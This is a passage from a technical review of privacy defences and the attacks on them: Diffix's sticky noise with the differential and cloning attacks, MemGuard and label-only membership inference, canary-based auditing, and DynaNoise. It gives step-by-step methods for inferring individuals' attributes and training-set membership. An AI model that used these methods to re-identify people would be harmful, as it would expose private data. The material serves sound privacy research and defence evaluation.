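The makers added dynamic noise to stop a simpler attack. Suppose a department has one woman, and an analyst asks for the number of people in each salary band, first in the whole department and then among its men. With static noise alone, the two answers would differ by the same amount in every band except the woman's, so the analyst could tell which band she is in. Dynamic noise makes the differences vary across bands.

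### What the makers claimed

In *Diffix-Birch*, Francis, Probst-Eide and colleagues (2018) presented Diffix as a practical alternative to differential privacy. They said it needed little noise and no privacy budget, so an analyst could ask unlimited questions.

Diffix's makers also claimed that its answers were legally anonymous, which matters commercially because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous data. In 2014 the Article 29 Working Party, a body of European data protection regulators, listed three risks that anonymisation should prevent: singling out a person, linking records about the same person, and inferring a person's attributes. The makers tested Diffix against these risks. According to Gadotti and colleagues, the makers said that the French regulator, CNIL, had found that Diffix offered GDPR-level anonymisation in all cases, and that the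 certification company TÜViT had approved it.

Francis, Munz and Probst Eide (2017) promised "instant compliance" in their workshop slides, *Diffix*, but acknowledged that the system was complex, had no formal model and had changed since CNIL evaluated it. They concluded that no existing authority could evaluate it adequately, and proposed paying outsiders to break it. Aircloak launched such a bounty programme in December 2017.

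### What depends on the data

The noise in a single count has variance 2h, which anyone can work out from the query. This variance does not depend on the data, so the earlier calculation with two variances does not apply to one answer. On its own, an answer would satisfy differential privacy, provided the count is too large for suppression to matter. With five conditions the variance is 10, which gives an ε of about 1.2 at δ = 10^-5.

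The value of the dynamic noise depends on the data, because the people who match a query determine the seed. An analyst cannot see this in one answer, which combines the noise with the count. But subtracting one answer from another cancels any noise they share, and how much they share depends on whether the same people matched both queries, so the variance of the difference depends on the data. Adding up an ε of 1.2 for each query would not account for this, because composition assumes that each answer uses fresh noise.

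For sums, even the variance of a single answer depends on the data. Francis (2021) explains in *Specification of Diffix Dogwood* that the noise must be large enough to hide the biggest contributors, and that Diffix also reports the noise level. If one employee earns far more than anyone else, an analyst could request total salaries by gender and infer that employee's gender from which total has more noise. Diffix defends against this by shrinking extreme values before setting the noise and reporting the noise level only approximately.

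### The differential attack

Suppose an attacker knows that Bob is in a company database and knows k facts that together identify him uniquely. They want to know whether he has a high salary. For k = 5, the facts might be his age, department, postcode, gender and starting year. The attacker sends two queries:

- **Query A** counts the people who match Bob's department, postcode, gender and starting year and do not have a high salary.
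- **Query B** counts the same people, but adds the condition "age is not 40".

Bob is the only person who could be in A but not in B, since nobody else shares all five facts. If he has a high salary, he is in neither, so the two queries match the same people. Otherwise, he is in A only, and the true counts differ by 1.

Query A has five conditions and B has six, so there are 22 noise values in all. The five conditions they share have the same static noise in both queries, and subtracting B from A cancels it. This leaves 12 values: the static and dynamic noise for "age is not 40", and five dynamic values from each query for the shared conditions. If Bob has a high salary, the matching people are the same, so those ten dynamic values also cancel in pairs. Otherwise all 12 remain. For general k, writing N(mean, variance) for a normal distribution, the difference z follows

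- N(0, 2) if Bob has a high salary
- N(1, 2k + 2) if he does not.

For k = 5, the second distribution is N(1, 12). The attacker then applies a likelihood ratio test, as in LiRA. The log of the ratio, with "no high salary" on top, is

z²/4 − (z − 1)²/24 − ½ ln 6.

A difference of 6 is about 1,170 times more likely if Bob does not have a high salary, while a difference of 0 is about 2.6 times more likely if he does. Differences of −2.33 and 1.93 are equally likely in both cases, so the attacker guesses "high salary" between those values and "no high salary" outside them. If the two cases are equally likely to begin with, this guess is right 71% of the time.

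Most of that success comes from the difference in the noise's variance. If the variance had been 12 in both cases, leaving only the difference of 1 in the counts, the best guess would have been right 56% of the time.

The attacker can also repeat the test with different queries. Leaving out each of the five facts in turn gives five pairs, and asking about people who do have high salaries gives five more, with the two distributions swapped. The attacker makes these 20 queries and multiplies the ten likelihood ratios. In theory, the accuracy is about 97%. Gadotti and colleagues measured 92.6% on an artificial dataset that contained every combination of five attributes with 12 possible values each, so suppression rarely interfered.

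The same trick can test membership. If the attacker drops the salary condition and knows that nobody else shares Bob's five facts, the two queries match different people only if Bob is in the database. Gadotti and colleagues did not test this version, but they describe a separate membership attack on Diffix by Apostolos Pyrgelis and co-authors. That attack used a classifier trained on counts of people at different places and times. The classifier correctly identified 50 of 62 people as present, but the attack needed about 32,000 queries and detailed knowledge of people's movements.

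### The cloning attack

On real data, the differential attack often fails because its queries match too few people and Diffix suppresses the answers. It also requires the attacker to know that no one else matches the facts used to identify Bob. The cloning attack avoids both problems by adding dummy conditions, such as "age is not 15" in a database of adults, which change the noise without changing who matches.

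The attacker again sends pairs of queries that differ only in whether they exclude Bob, but adds different dummy conditions to each pair. If Bob has the secret attribute, the same people match both queries, so the noise from the dummy conditions cancels and every pair gives the same difference. If he lacks it, the dynamic noise from the dummy conditions does not cancel, and the differences vary from pair to pair.

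The attacker therefore only has to compute the sample variance of the differences. Without rounding, it would be 0 if Bob has the attribute and about 2 on average if he does not. Rounding the answers to whole numbers can raise the variance slightly above 0 in the first case, so Gadotti and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.7.

Without rounding, the differences are all equal with probability 1 in one case and, apart from rare coincidences in the random numbers, with probability 0 in the other. The two databases are neighbours because they differ only in Bob's record. As with the five debts, no finite ε is large enough to give differential privacy unless δ is 1.

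The attacker can also check the attack's assumptions. Dummy conditions do not change who matches, so if one query in a group gets a positive answer, Diffix has not suppressed any of the others. To check that Bob is unique, the attacker asks how many people share all the facts they know about him. An answer of zero suggests that very few do. The attack still works if several people share those facts, as long as they all have the same value for the secret attribute.

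### Results on four datasets

Gadotti and colleagues reimplemented Diffix's counting mechanism from its makers' published description and targeted 1,000 randomly chosen people in each of four datasets. The secrets they tried to infer were salary class, whether a credit application succeeded, whether a person had any income, and whether a phone user was active at a given place and time. The table shows the percentage of secrets each attack inferred correctly. "Attackable" people are those for whom the cloning attack's checks passed.

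| Dataset | People | Facts known | Differential attack | Cloning attack, attackable people | Cloning attack, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (US census) | 30,162 | 10 | 68.4% | 93.3% | 87.0% |
| Credit applications | 690 | 15 | 64.0% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Census (US census) | 199,523 | 40 | 68.8% | 97.1% | 91.6% |
| Phone records | 2,000,000 | 6 | 68.8% | 91.3% | 91.3% |

The paper's headline range of 93.3% to 97.1% covers only the first three datasets. The fourth, a synthetic one, falls just below it. At least 94.6% of people in every dataset could be attacked.

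The attack worked just as well when Gadotti and colleagues replaced the secret values in the Adult data with random ones, so it was not predicting salaries from people's other characteristics.

The attack also needed few queries. On the Adult data it used a median of 304 per person and a maximum of 5,310, mostly to search for a usable combination of known facts. A second version chose one promising combination at the start and used at most 32 queries. It could attack only 55.4% of people, but was right about 91.7% of them. A query limit would therefore have to be very low to prevent the attack, and Diffix's main selling point was that it allowed unlimited queries.

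### Why repeating the noise did not help

Sticky noise does stop an analyst from averaging the noise away by repeating a question, since every repeat gets the same answer.

But an attacker can get fresh noise by rewriting the query so that it still asks for the same count. Francis and colleagues recount in *Diffix-Birch* that Denning and co-authors had proposed seeding noise from the query decades earlier, and had recognised that adding conditions with no effect would defeat it. Such conditions are difficult to detect in a language as rich as SQL. Francis acknowledges that even in the 2020 version, an analyst could exclude the same text value by its first letter, then its first two letters and so on, and get different noise each time, though he knew of no attack that could exploit this.

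Repeating the noise also created the leak, because the noise in two answers cancels only if it is repeated. With fresh noise, the difference between queries A and B would have a variance of 22 whatever Bob's salary, and an attacker with one pair of answers would guess correctly only 54% of the time. Reaching 97% would take about 300 pairs, compared with ten for the differential attack. Diffix would still need a privacy budget with fresh noise, but the privacy loss from each answer would be predictable.

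An attacker can also recover records without repeating any count. Cohen and Nissim (2018), in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, entered the bounty programme and asked about many different, random-looking groups of people. Each answer gave an approximate equation for the secret values of everyone in the group, and solving the equations together recovered those values. Aircloak responded by restricting the SQL functions that Cohen and Nissim had used to select the groups.

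### The makers' reply and later versions

Gadotti and colleagues published the differential attack in April 2018. Paul Francis, who designed Diffix, and Aircloak's chief executive acknowledged the vulnerability in a reply quoted on the website of the researchers' Computational Privacy Group. They argued that the conditions for exploiting it were "so rare as to be practically non-existent", based on public datasets where the attack succeeded only sometimes. The differential attack's modest results on real data lend this some support, but the cloning attack, published that July, does not have the same limitations.

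Aircloak then proposed removing conditions that had little effect on the answer. Gadotti and colleagues objected that the choice of which conditions to remove would depend on the data. For example, if Diffix always removed "age is not 15", an analyst would learn that the database contained few or no 15-year-olds.

The 2020 version, Dogwood, uses different rules. It adds no dynamic noise for ranges, such as "age between 0 and 1000". It also refuses conditions that exclude a value, such as "age is not 15", unless that value is one of the 200 most common in its column and at least ten people have it. These rules block the dummy conditions used in the published attack, but the rule about excluded values also depends on the data. Francis considers it unimportant that Diffix checks the minimum of ten against exact counts, but if exactly ten people have a value and one leaves, Diffix will start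 refusing the condition after its next monthly update. An attacker who knows about the other nine can then learn whether the tenth is in the database.

The next version, Elm, removed most of SQL (Francis, Probst-Eide and colleagues, *Diffix Elm*, 2022). Analysts can only count people or rows, grouped by column values, so they can't write a condition such as "age is not 40". Elm still seeds its noise from the set of matching people and still allows unlimited queries. Its makers accept that it is weaker than differential privacy with a small ε, but argue that it is anonymous because none of the attacks they know of is effective against it when it is properly configured.

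Diffix's developers say it never achieved widespread use, even though academics and charities could use it for free. They blame the difficulty of installing it, using it and getting data protection officers to approve it. Development moved to a project called Open Diffix, which *Experiments & Analysis of Privacy-Preserving SQL Query Sanitization Systems* (2025) lists as supporting only counts.

Gadotti and colleagues concluded that Diffix alone probably failed the 2014 test for anonymity, because an attacker could infer people's attributes. The European Data Protection Board's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) keep that test's three criteria in revised form. Data that pass all three count as anonymous, while data that fail one may still be anonymous, but only if further analysis shows that nobody is likely to be identifiable by means that someone could reasonably be expected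 to use.

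## MemGuard: noise crafted for each answer

*MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019) adds noise to the answers of a trained classifier, whereas Diffix added it to counts from a database. MemGuard was an early defence against membership inference that chose the noise separately for each query.

A classifier typically returns a confidence score for every class, and the scores add up to 1. MemGuard alters these scores before the user sees them, without changing the classifier. Attackers of the time, like Shokri and colleagues, usually fed the scores to a second classifier. An adversarial example, an input with a small change chosen to cause a mistake, can fool such a classifier. MemGuard turns each score vector into an adversarial example against the attacker's classifier.

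### Choosing the change

The defender does not know which classifier the attacker will use, so they train a stand-in, g, which takes a score vector s and returns the probability that the record was a member. They train g on the scores the model gives to its training records and to some records it was not trained on. Jia and colleagues rely on the fact that adversarial examples often transfer between classifiers, so a change that fools g will probably fool other attack classifiers too.

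For each query, the defender would ideally choose random noise n that solves this problem:

minimise |E[g(s + n)] − 0.5|

subject to three constraints:

- the highest-scoring class stays the same
- E‖n‖₁ ≤ B
- the new scores are at least 0 and add up to 1.

Here ‖n‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes to the scores, which ranges from 0 to 2, and B is the distortion budget. Jia and colleagues write the budget as ε, but it is unrelated to the ε of differential privacy.

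Searching over every possible noise distribution is too hard, so MemGuard considers only two options for each answer: leave the scores alone, or add one particular change, r. It looks for the smallest r that makes g return 0.5 without changing the top class. The search adjusts the logits in small steps and converts them back to probabilities each time, so the result is always a valid set of scores. MemGuard then applies r with probability

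p = min(B/‖r‖₁, 1).

Suppose a model sorts patients into three diagnoses and gives one of its training records the scores (0.90, 0.07, 0.03). From these scores, the stand-in classifier g puts the probability that the record is a member at 0.8. The search finds r = (−0.30, +0.20, +0.10), which changes the scores to (0.60, 0.27, 0.13) and g's output to 0.5. The absolute changes add up to 0.6. With a budget of 0.2, MemGuard adds r with probability 1/3, so the average output of g falls only from 0.8 to 0.7. With a budget of 0.6 or more, MemGuard always adds r, and g always returns 0.5.

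If MemGuard made this random choice afresh each time, an attacker could repeat the query and see both vectors. The attacker could work out from the distance between them that p is 1/3, and so that the vector returned two thirds of the time was the true one. MemGuard therefore rounds the query, hashes it, and computes the random number from the hash, so the same query always gets the same answer. Diffix's sticky noise serves the same purpose.

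### A guarantee about distortion

MemGuard guarantees that the predicted label never changes and that the expected distortion stays within the budget. Both guarantees keep the answers useful to an honest user. For privacy, MemGuard only brings the average output of g as close to 0.5 as the budget allows. Unlike differential privacy, this does not limit what an attacker can learn with a different classifier or with none.

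The noise depends on the private data because the change r and the probability p are computed from the model's scores, and because the defender trained g on the scores of real members. In the example, the patient's answer can take only two values. If the hospital retrained the model without one record, the scores might become (0.88, 0.08, 0.04), and the answer would usually take one of two different values. Anyone who could work out both models' scores could tell from one answer which model produced it. As with the five debts, no finite ε bounds this difference unless δ is 1. Randomness in training would make the models harder to tell apart in practice, but nobody has shown how much harder.

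### The original results

Jia and colleagues tested MemGuard on location check-ins, Texas hospital records and images of colorectal tissue. Without the defence, their best attacks were right 81.1%, 74.0% and 63.3% of the time, respectively. With a budget of about 0.8, every attack they tried on the location data fell to 50% accuracy, which is no better than guessing. MemGuard changed none of the predicted labels. Model stacking, another defence, which combines several models, also reduced attack accuracy to 50% on the location data, but it changed 56% of the labels.

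However, the same paper reports that the location model classified 100% of its training records correctly and only 60.3% of new ones. An attacker who knows a record's true class can simply guess "member" whenever the model gets it right. The expected accuracy of this gap attack is

½ + (training accuracy − test accuracy)/2,

which comes to 69.8% for the location model, 74.2% for the hospital model and 63.5% for the tissue model. MemGuard cannot lower these figures, because it never changes a label. The tests missed this partly because the basic neural-network attack received the scores sorted by size, so it could not tell whether the top class was the correct one.

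### Attacks that use only the label

Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, called defences like MemGuard "confidence masking" and showed that an attacker can do better than the gap attack without seeing any scores. Their attacks measure how far a record is from the decision boundary. For logistic regression, a simple classifier with two classes and a weight vector w, this distance is

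log(p/(1 − p)) / ‖w‖,

where p is the model's confidence. Knowing the distance is therefore as good as knowing the confidence, and Choquette-Choo and colleagues expected something similar to hold for neural networks.

The simplest way to estimate the distance is to add random noise to the record many times, query the model on each copy and count how often the label stays correct. Training records tend to withstand more noise. For images, the attacker can instead rotate or shift the picture, or use an algorithm that searches for the nearest point where the label changes. That search needed about 2,500 queries per record, which cost around $0.25 at the time.

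Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested a version of MemGuard that could change the scores by any amount, provided the label stayed the same. The table shows the percentage of correct guesses when half the candidates were members. The noise attack used 10,000 queries per record.

| Dataset | Gap attack | Confidence attack, no defence | Confidence attack, MemGuard | Label-only noise attack, with or without MemGuard |
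|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas hospital records | 73.9 | 84.0 | 50.0 | 80.3 |
| Purchases | 67.1 | 86.1 | 50.0 | 87.4 |
| Locations | 72.1 | 92.6 | 50.0 | 89.2 |
| Adult (US census) | 58.7 | 59.9 | 50.0 | 58.7 |

MemGuard had no effect on the label-only attack. Choquette-Choo and colleagues therefore suggest comparing a confidence attack with the gap attack. If the confidence attack does much worse, the defence is probably masking the scores without removing the leak.

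In *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, Song and Mittal (2020) reached a similar conclusion using simple thresholds on the scores, one for each class. They measured attack accuracies of 69.1% on the location data and 74.2% on the hospital data, where Jia and colleagues had reported 50.1% and 50.3%. Checking only whether the predicted label was correct gave 68.7% and 74.2%, so almost all of this accuracy came from the label. MemGuard had therefore hidden most of what the scores add to the label. By Song and Mittal's count, it lowered the accuracy of the best attack by 12 percentage points on the location data and 5 on the hospital data.

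Song and Mittal also explained why the original attacks were so weak. Four of the six, including random guessing, made no allowance for the defence. The fifth rounded the scores to one decimal place, which does not help when the noise is large. The sixth used a training method meant to resist adversarial examples, but this method generalises poorly to new records. They recommend testing a defence against an attacker who knows exactly how it works, applies it to their own shadow models and learns from the protected outputs.

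### Who the attacker can identify

The attack accuracies from 2020 are averages, so they show little about the risk to any one person. Against the 2019 location model, the gap attack would correctly label every member, but it would also label 60% of non-members as members. Carlini and colleagues recommend measuring the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% or less. *OSLO* (2024), which proposes a replacement attack that needs only one query, notes that the early label-only attacks look much weaker by this measure.

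Even this measure is an average over all members, so it can hide one member's loss of privacy. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, illustrate this with a "name and shame" defence that publishes whether one chosen person is in the training set and reveals nothing about anyone else. On a dataset of 50,000 records, an attacker's true positive rate could exceed the false positive rate by at most 0.002 percentage points, so the defence would pass the usual test even though the chosen person would have no privacy.

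Real models also leak more about some examples than others. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 models trained on random halves of CIFAR-10 to measure how easily LiRA could detect whether each image was in the training data. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the average true positive rate was 4%, but for the most vulnerable image it was 99.9%. The most vulnerable images included mislabelled pictures and unusual ones, such as a boat on land.

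Few researchers can train 20,000 models to test one defence, so Aerni and colleagues use 500 canaries, which are records designed to be as vulnerable as the most vulnerable real ones. They train 64 models, each with a random half of the canaries in its training data. For most defences, ordinary images with random wrong labels work well as canaries, because a model can only learn a wrong label by memorising it.

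They left out MemGuard because earlier work had already broken it, but included HAMP, a later confidence-masking defence by Chen and Pattabiraman. HAMP trains the model to be less confident, then replaces its scores with random ones that keep the classes in the same order. The table shows results for HAMP and three other defences, with an undefended model and three versions of DP-SGD for comparison. DP-SGD, the standard method for training with differential privacy, limits each record's influence on every training step and adds noise. The last two columns give true positive rates at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

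| Method | Approach | Test accuracy | LiRA, ordinary records | Adapted test, canaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | randomises the scores | 88.0% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | stops the training loss from falling too low | 88.6% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA | learns from models that did not see the record | 92.9% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| DFKD | learns from synthetic images | 91.8% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | clips and adds noise in training | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
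| DP-SGD, high accuracy | same, tuned for accuracy | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, very high accuracy | same, tuned further | 91.8% | 4.8% | 63.2% |
| No defence | none | 94.1% | 13.4% | 100.0% |

The new test changed the ranking of the four defences as well as their measured results. DFKD appeared to be the most private on ordinary records, but was almost the worst on canaries. HAMP was tested with a label-only attack that tried 18 shifted and flipped copies of each image, and on ordinary records this attack was almost three times as successful as LiRA. On canaries it identified 28.5% of members, so an attacker who sees only labels can identify individuals with confidence.

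The canaries have to suit the defence. SELENA's designers, for example, proved that its first stage reveals nothing about a record if the attacker queries only that record, but a mislabelled picture can still influence the model's answer for a similar picture. When Aerni and colleagues added near-duplicates to the mislabelled canaries, the true positive rate rose from 13.8% to 52.7%.

DP-SGD did best at medium and high accuracy, but its formal privacy guarantee does not explain these results. The medium-accuracy version had an ε above 3,000 and the high-accuracy version one above 10^8, both too large for the guarantee to be meaningful. The evidence for its protection is therefore experimental, as it is for the other defences, and a stronger attack could overturn it. The results also come from a single dataset, and the protection collapsed when Aerni and colleagues pushed for less than one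 percentage point of extra accuracy.

### Testing a defence today

The models that MemGuard protected in 2019 were badly overfitted, with gaps of 27 to 48 percentage points between training and test accuracy. Models that generalise better leak less through their labels, but they also have less leakage for MemGuard to reduce. *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense* (2025) found that MemGuard had almost no benefit on DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model.

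Attackers of large language models often see only the generated text, not scores. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) found that older label-only attacks barely work on pretraining data, which a model sees only a few times, but are highly effective on the data used to fine-tune personalised models. The paper's own attack estimates how probable a text is under the model by comparing the meaning of the words the model generates with those in the text. On five open models, it performed about as well as advanced attacks that use the logits. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) extends label-only attacks from single texts to entities, which is closer to what someone worried about their privacy would want to know.

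In *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) also identify two errors in how researchers measure attacks. First, shadow models usually train on random halves of one fixed pool of records, so they resemble one another more than models trained on fresh data would. This can halve the measured variance and make attacks look stronger than they are. If all the variation comes from the choice of records, a true area under the ROC curve of 0.70 would appear as 0.77. Second, a single threshold for all records, set for an overall false positive rate of 0.1%, can produce very different rates for different records. Aerni and colleagues' figures of 4% and 99.9% both come from models trained on halves of one pool, so the first error probably affects both and is unlikely to explain the gap between them.

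A defence can also look too good if the attacker used to test it has too few resources. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) cites a finding that LiRA does little better than guessing with only two shadow models. The choice of canaries matters for language models too. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026), only specially generated synthetic canaries gave a clear sign of memorisation in a model fine-tuned with very little DP-SGD noise.

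Protecting only the most vulnerable records requires identifying them reliably. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues found that the records LiRA flags at very low false positive rates change considerably from one training run to the next, though its ranking of records is more stable. Removing the vulnerable records may also make others more vulnerable, an effect known as the privacy onion. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) checked for this effect with 1,000 models trained on handwritten digits. After its filtering defence, even the most exposed remaining record leaked much less than the original canary had.

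*Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) meets several of these standards in testing its defence. The attacker knows the defence and goes after the 24 most vulnerable targets. At a false positive rate of 1%, this attacker identified 1% of the protected members in one setting and none in the other, no better than guessing. Two further attacks, designed to exploit what the first might miss, also did no better than chance. The paper does not claim that the defence will withstand every future attack.

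## DynaNoise: noise that follows the model's confidence

MemGuard searches for a suitable change to every answer. *DynaNoise* (Forough and Haddadi, 2025) reports tests in which this made a classifier 199 times slower to respond. The paper's own defence, also called DynaNoise, replaces the search with a short formula that adds more noise when the model is more confident, and it slowed responses by only 1%. The formula targets confident answers because membership attacks exploit overconfidence. If models are unusually confident about their training records, these answers are the most likely to reveal that a record was used in training.

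A journal published a revised version in 2026 as *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense* and certified that its reviewers had reproduced the results from the code. The figures below come from that version unless otherwise stated.

### From confidence to noise

For a query q, a classifier with k classes computes logits z₁ to z_k. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. DynaNoise then takes four steps:

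1. Compute the entropy of the probabilities, H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. This is 0 if one class has all the probability and log k if every class has an equal share.
2. Turn the entropy into a score, R(q) = 1 − H(p)/log k, which runs from 0 for a completely uncertain answer to 1 for a completely confident one.
3. Add independent Gaussian noise to each logit, with variance σ(q)² = σ₀²(1 + λR(q)).
4. Divide the noisy logits by a temperature T, which is greater than 1, and apply softmax again.

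The owner of the model chooses σ₀², λ and T. Dividing by T flattens the probabilities without changing their order.

An interactive demonstration by Forough and Haddadi (2026), also called *DynaNoise*, starts with σ₀² = 0.10, λ = 3 and T = 4. The published results may have used different settings, since the paper lists settings for the five rival defences but not for DynaNoise. The table applies the demonstration's settings to two answers from a ten-class model. In each answer, the nine less likely classes share the remaining probability equally.

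| | Confident answer | Uncertain answer |
|---|---|---|
| Top class, original probability | 99% | 30% |
| Entropy H(p), in nats | 0.078 | 2.149 |
| Score R(q) | 0.966 | 0.067 |
| Noise variance σ(q)² | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| Top class after temperature alone | 37.8% | 13.5% |
| Standard deviation that the noise adds | 3.9 points | 1.1 points |

The confident answer gets more than three times the noise variance of the uncertain one. But most of the change to the confident answer comes from the temperature, which lowers the top class's probability by 61 percentage points. The noise then moves the result by about 4 points.

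Adding more noise to confident answers also protects accuracy. In the confident answer, the top logit is 6.8 above the others, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.62 will almost never change the predicted label. In the uncertain answer, the lead is only 1.35, and even the smaller noise changes the label 2% to 3% of the time.

### The reported results

Forough and Haddadi tested DynaNoise on two image datasets and one text dataset. They trained AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-10, which contains photographs from ten ImageNet classes. They trained DistilBERT on SST-2, a set of sentences labelled positive or negative. They used 70% of the data to train and test each target model and gave the attacker the other 30%.

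Two of the six attacks used fixed thresholds. The confidence attack classified a record as a member if the top probability was above 0.9, and the loss attack if the loss was below 0.5. Two more put thresholds on the entropy and on a version of it that accounts for the true label. The fifth trained a classifier on the outputs of a shadow model, and the sixth was a form of LiRA. The table shows the percentage of correct guesses before and after DynaNoise, with the model's test accuracy in the first row.

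| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-10 | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model accuracy | 78.75 → 78.07 | 79.58 → 79.62 | 86.35 → 86.12 |
| Confidence attack | 61.24 → 50.14 | 58.24 → 53.16 | 51.62 → 50.00 |
| Loss attack | 61.80 → 52.19 | 60.03 → 59.44 | 53.35 → 50.14 |
| Shadow-model attack | 63.87 → 50.53 | 58.17 → 55.49 | 55.71 → 50.00 |
| LiRA | 60.97 → 53.42 | 57.21 → 55.98 | 53.64 → 50.23 |
| Entropy attack | 61.32 → 50.16 | 53.57 → 51.39 | 55.58 → 50.00 |
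| Modified entropy attack | 63.86 → 50.49 | 58.55 → 55.43 | 56.66 → 50.00 |

On CIFAR-10, every attack got much weaker and the model lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. DynaNoise partly failed on ImageNet-10, where the loss attack worked almost as well as before. The SST-2 model leaked little even without DynaNoise.

The LiRA in these tests is much weaker than the original. Forough and Haddadi trained only three shadow models according to the journal version, or five according to a preprint of February 2026. They also pooled the losses from all records into one pair of curves, which removes LiRA's record-by-record correction. On CIFAR-10 with no defence, their LiRA did worse than the simple shadow-model attack.

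All of the shadow models were also undefended, so the attacker learned to recognise members from ordinary outputs and applied this to outputs that DynaNoise had flattened. Song and Mittal had warned against this kind of test after MemGuard.

### How much the temperature contributes

On SST-2, four of the six attacks scored exactly 50.00% after DynaNoise. Random guessing scores close to 50%, but is unlikely to score exactly 50.00% four times. More plausibly, these attacks gave the same answer for every record, which scores exactly 50% when half the records are members.

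Temperature alone could cause this. With T = 4 and ten classes, a flattened probability exceeds the 0.9 threshold only if the original was above 99.99998%, again assuming the other classes are equally likely. With two classes, the original must be above 99.98%. The confidence attack would then label almost everyone a non-member, even if members' scores were still clearly higher than non-members'.

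In the first version of the paper, from 2025, DynaNoise appeared to cut the confidence attack's success from 69.56% to 27.85% on CIFAR-10 and from 79.13% to 23.54% on SST-2. Rates this low are odd, because if half the records had been members, an attacker could have reversed every guess and been right more than 70% of the time. More likely, most of the records used to test the attack were members, and the attack labelled almost every record a non-member. The preprint used figures like these to claim a fourfold improvement over SELENA on its combined score for privacy and accuracy, but the journal version no longer makes that claim.

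An attacker who knows T can undo the temperature exactly. Let z̃ᵢ be a noisy logit and p̂ᵢ the probability that the user sees. Then

T · log(p̂ᵢ/p̂ⱼ) = z̃ᵢ − z̃ⱼ,

so one answer reveals all the noisy logits, apart from a constant added to every one of them. That constant has no effect on the probabilities. An attacker who does not know T can still apply DynaNoise to their own shadow models and choose new thresholds. Likelihood ratios, on which LiRA relies, stay the same when every log-odds value is divided by the same number. This is reasoning from the algorithm, as are the other attacks on DynaNoise below. Nobody appears to have published an attack on it.

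Once the temperature is removed, the noise is the only protection left. Suppose the model gives a record's correct class 99% if it trained on that record and 90% if it did not. The log-odds differ by 2.4, while the noise at 99% has a standard deviation of about 0.66. An attacker who knew both probabilities could usually tell from one noisy reply whether the model trained on the record. In practice, the attacker has to estimate the probabilities with shadow models, and randomness in training makes this harder. That difficulty is not due to DynaNoise, since it would exist without the defence.

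The paper's experiments also suggest that temperature matters most. When Forough and Haddadi varied one setting at a time, raising σ₀² or λ reduced attack success only slightly. Raising the temperature T had a larger effect on the shadow-model attack, the modified entropy attack and LiRA. The main comparison does not include a model with temperature alone or one with constant noise, so it cannot show how much protection comes from matching the noise to each query.

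Two studies of language models tested temperature alone against attacks that compare a fine-tuned model's losses with a reference model's over short stretches of text. In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026), temperatures of 1.1 to 1.2 lowered the area under the ROC curve by less than 2%. A temperature of 1.5 lowered it by 8.8%, but the generated text became repetitive and incoherent. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a fall from 0.850 to 0.831 at moderate temperatures and calls the defence "a false sense of security". According to both papers, the protection is weak because flattening every prediction alike largely preserves the order of the losses that the attacks compare. A classifier can use a higher temperature because its predicted label does not change, but the order of the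 probabilities within each answer does not change either.

### MIDPUT and the average attacker

Forough and Haddadi rank defences by a score they call MIDPUT, short for Membership Inference Defense Privacy–Utility Trade-off. For each attack A, let Δ_A be the fall in its success rate, and let Δ_acc be the fall in the model's accuracy. With n attacks, the score is

MIDPUT = (1/n) Σ Δ_A − Δ_acc.

On CIFAR-10, DynaNoise lowered the success of the six attacks by an average of 11.0 percentage points and lowered the model's accuracy by 0.7 points. Its score is the difference, 10.3 points, or 0.103.

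A real attacker can use whichever attack works best, and an average may hide that it still works. The table compares MIDPUT with a stricter score that counts only the strongest attack before and after each defence. Both columns come from the published success rates and are in percentage points.

| Dataset | Defence | MIDPUT, six attacks | Strongest attack only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DynaNoise | 10.3 | 9.8 |
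| CIFAR-10 | HAMP | 7.6 | 9.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | SELENA | 7.3 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | RelaxLoss | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| ImageNet-10 | DynaNoise | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| ImageNet-10 | RelaxLoss | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| ImageNet-10 | SELENA | −4.3 | −3.3 |
| ImageNet-10 | HAMP | −6.2 | −4.1 |
| SST-2 | HAMP | 7.1 | 9.3 |
| SST-2 | DynaNoise | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| SST-2 | SELENA | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| SST-2 | RelaxLoss | 1.4 | 2.8 |

DynaNoise remains slightly ahead on CIFAR-10. It loses its lead on ImageNet-10 because the loss attack still succeeds against it 59.44% of the time. RelaxLoss keeps every attack below 55% there, but this lowers its accuracy by three points.

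Four of the 18 MIDPUT scores in the paper do not match the success rates it reports. The largest error is 1.2 points, but the errors do not affect DynaNoise's scores or its rank on any dataset.

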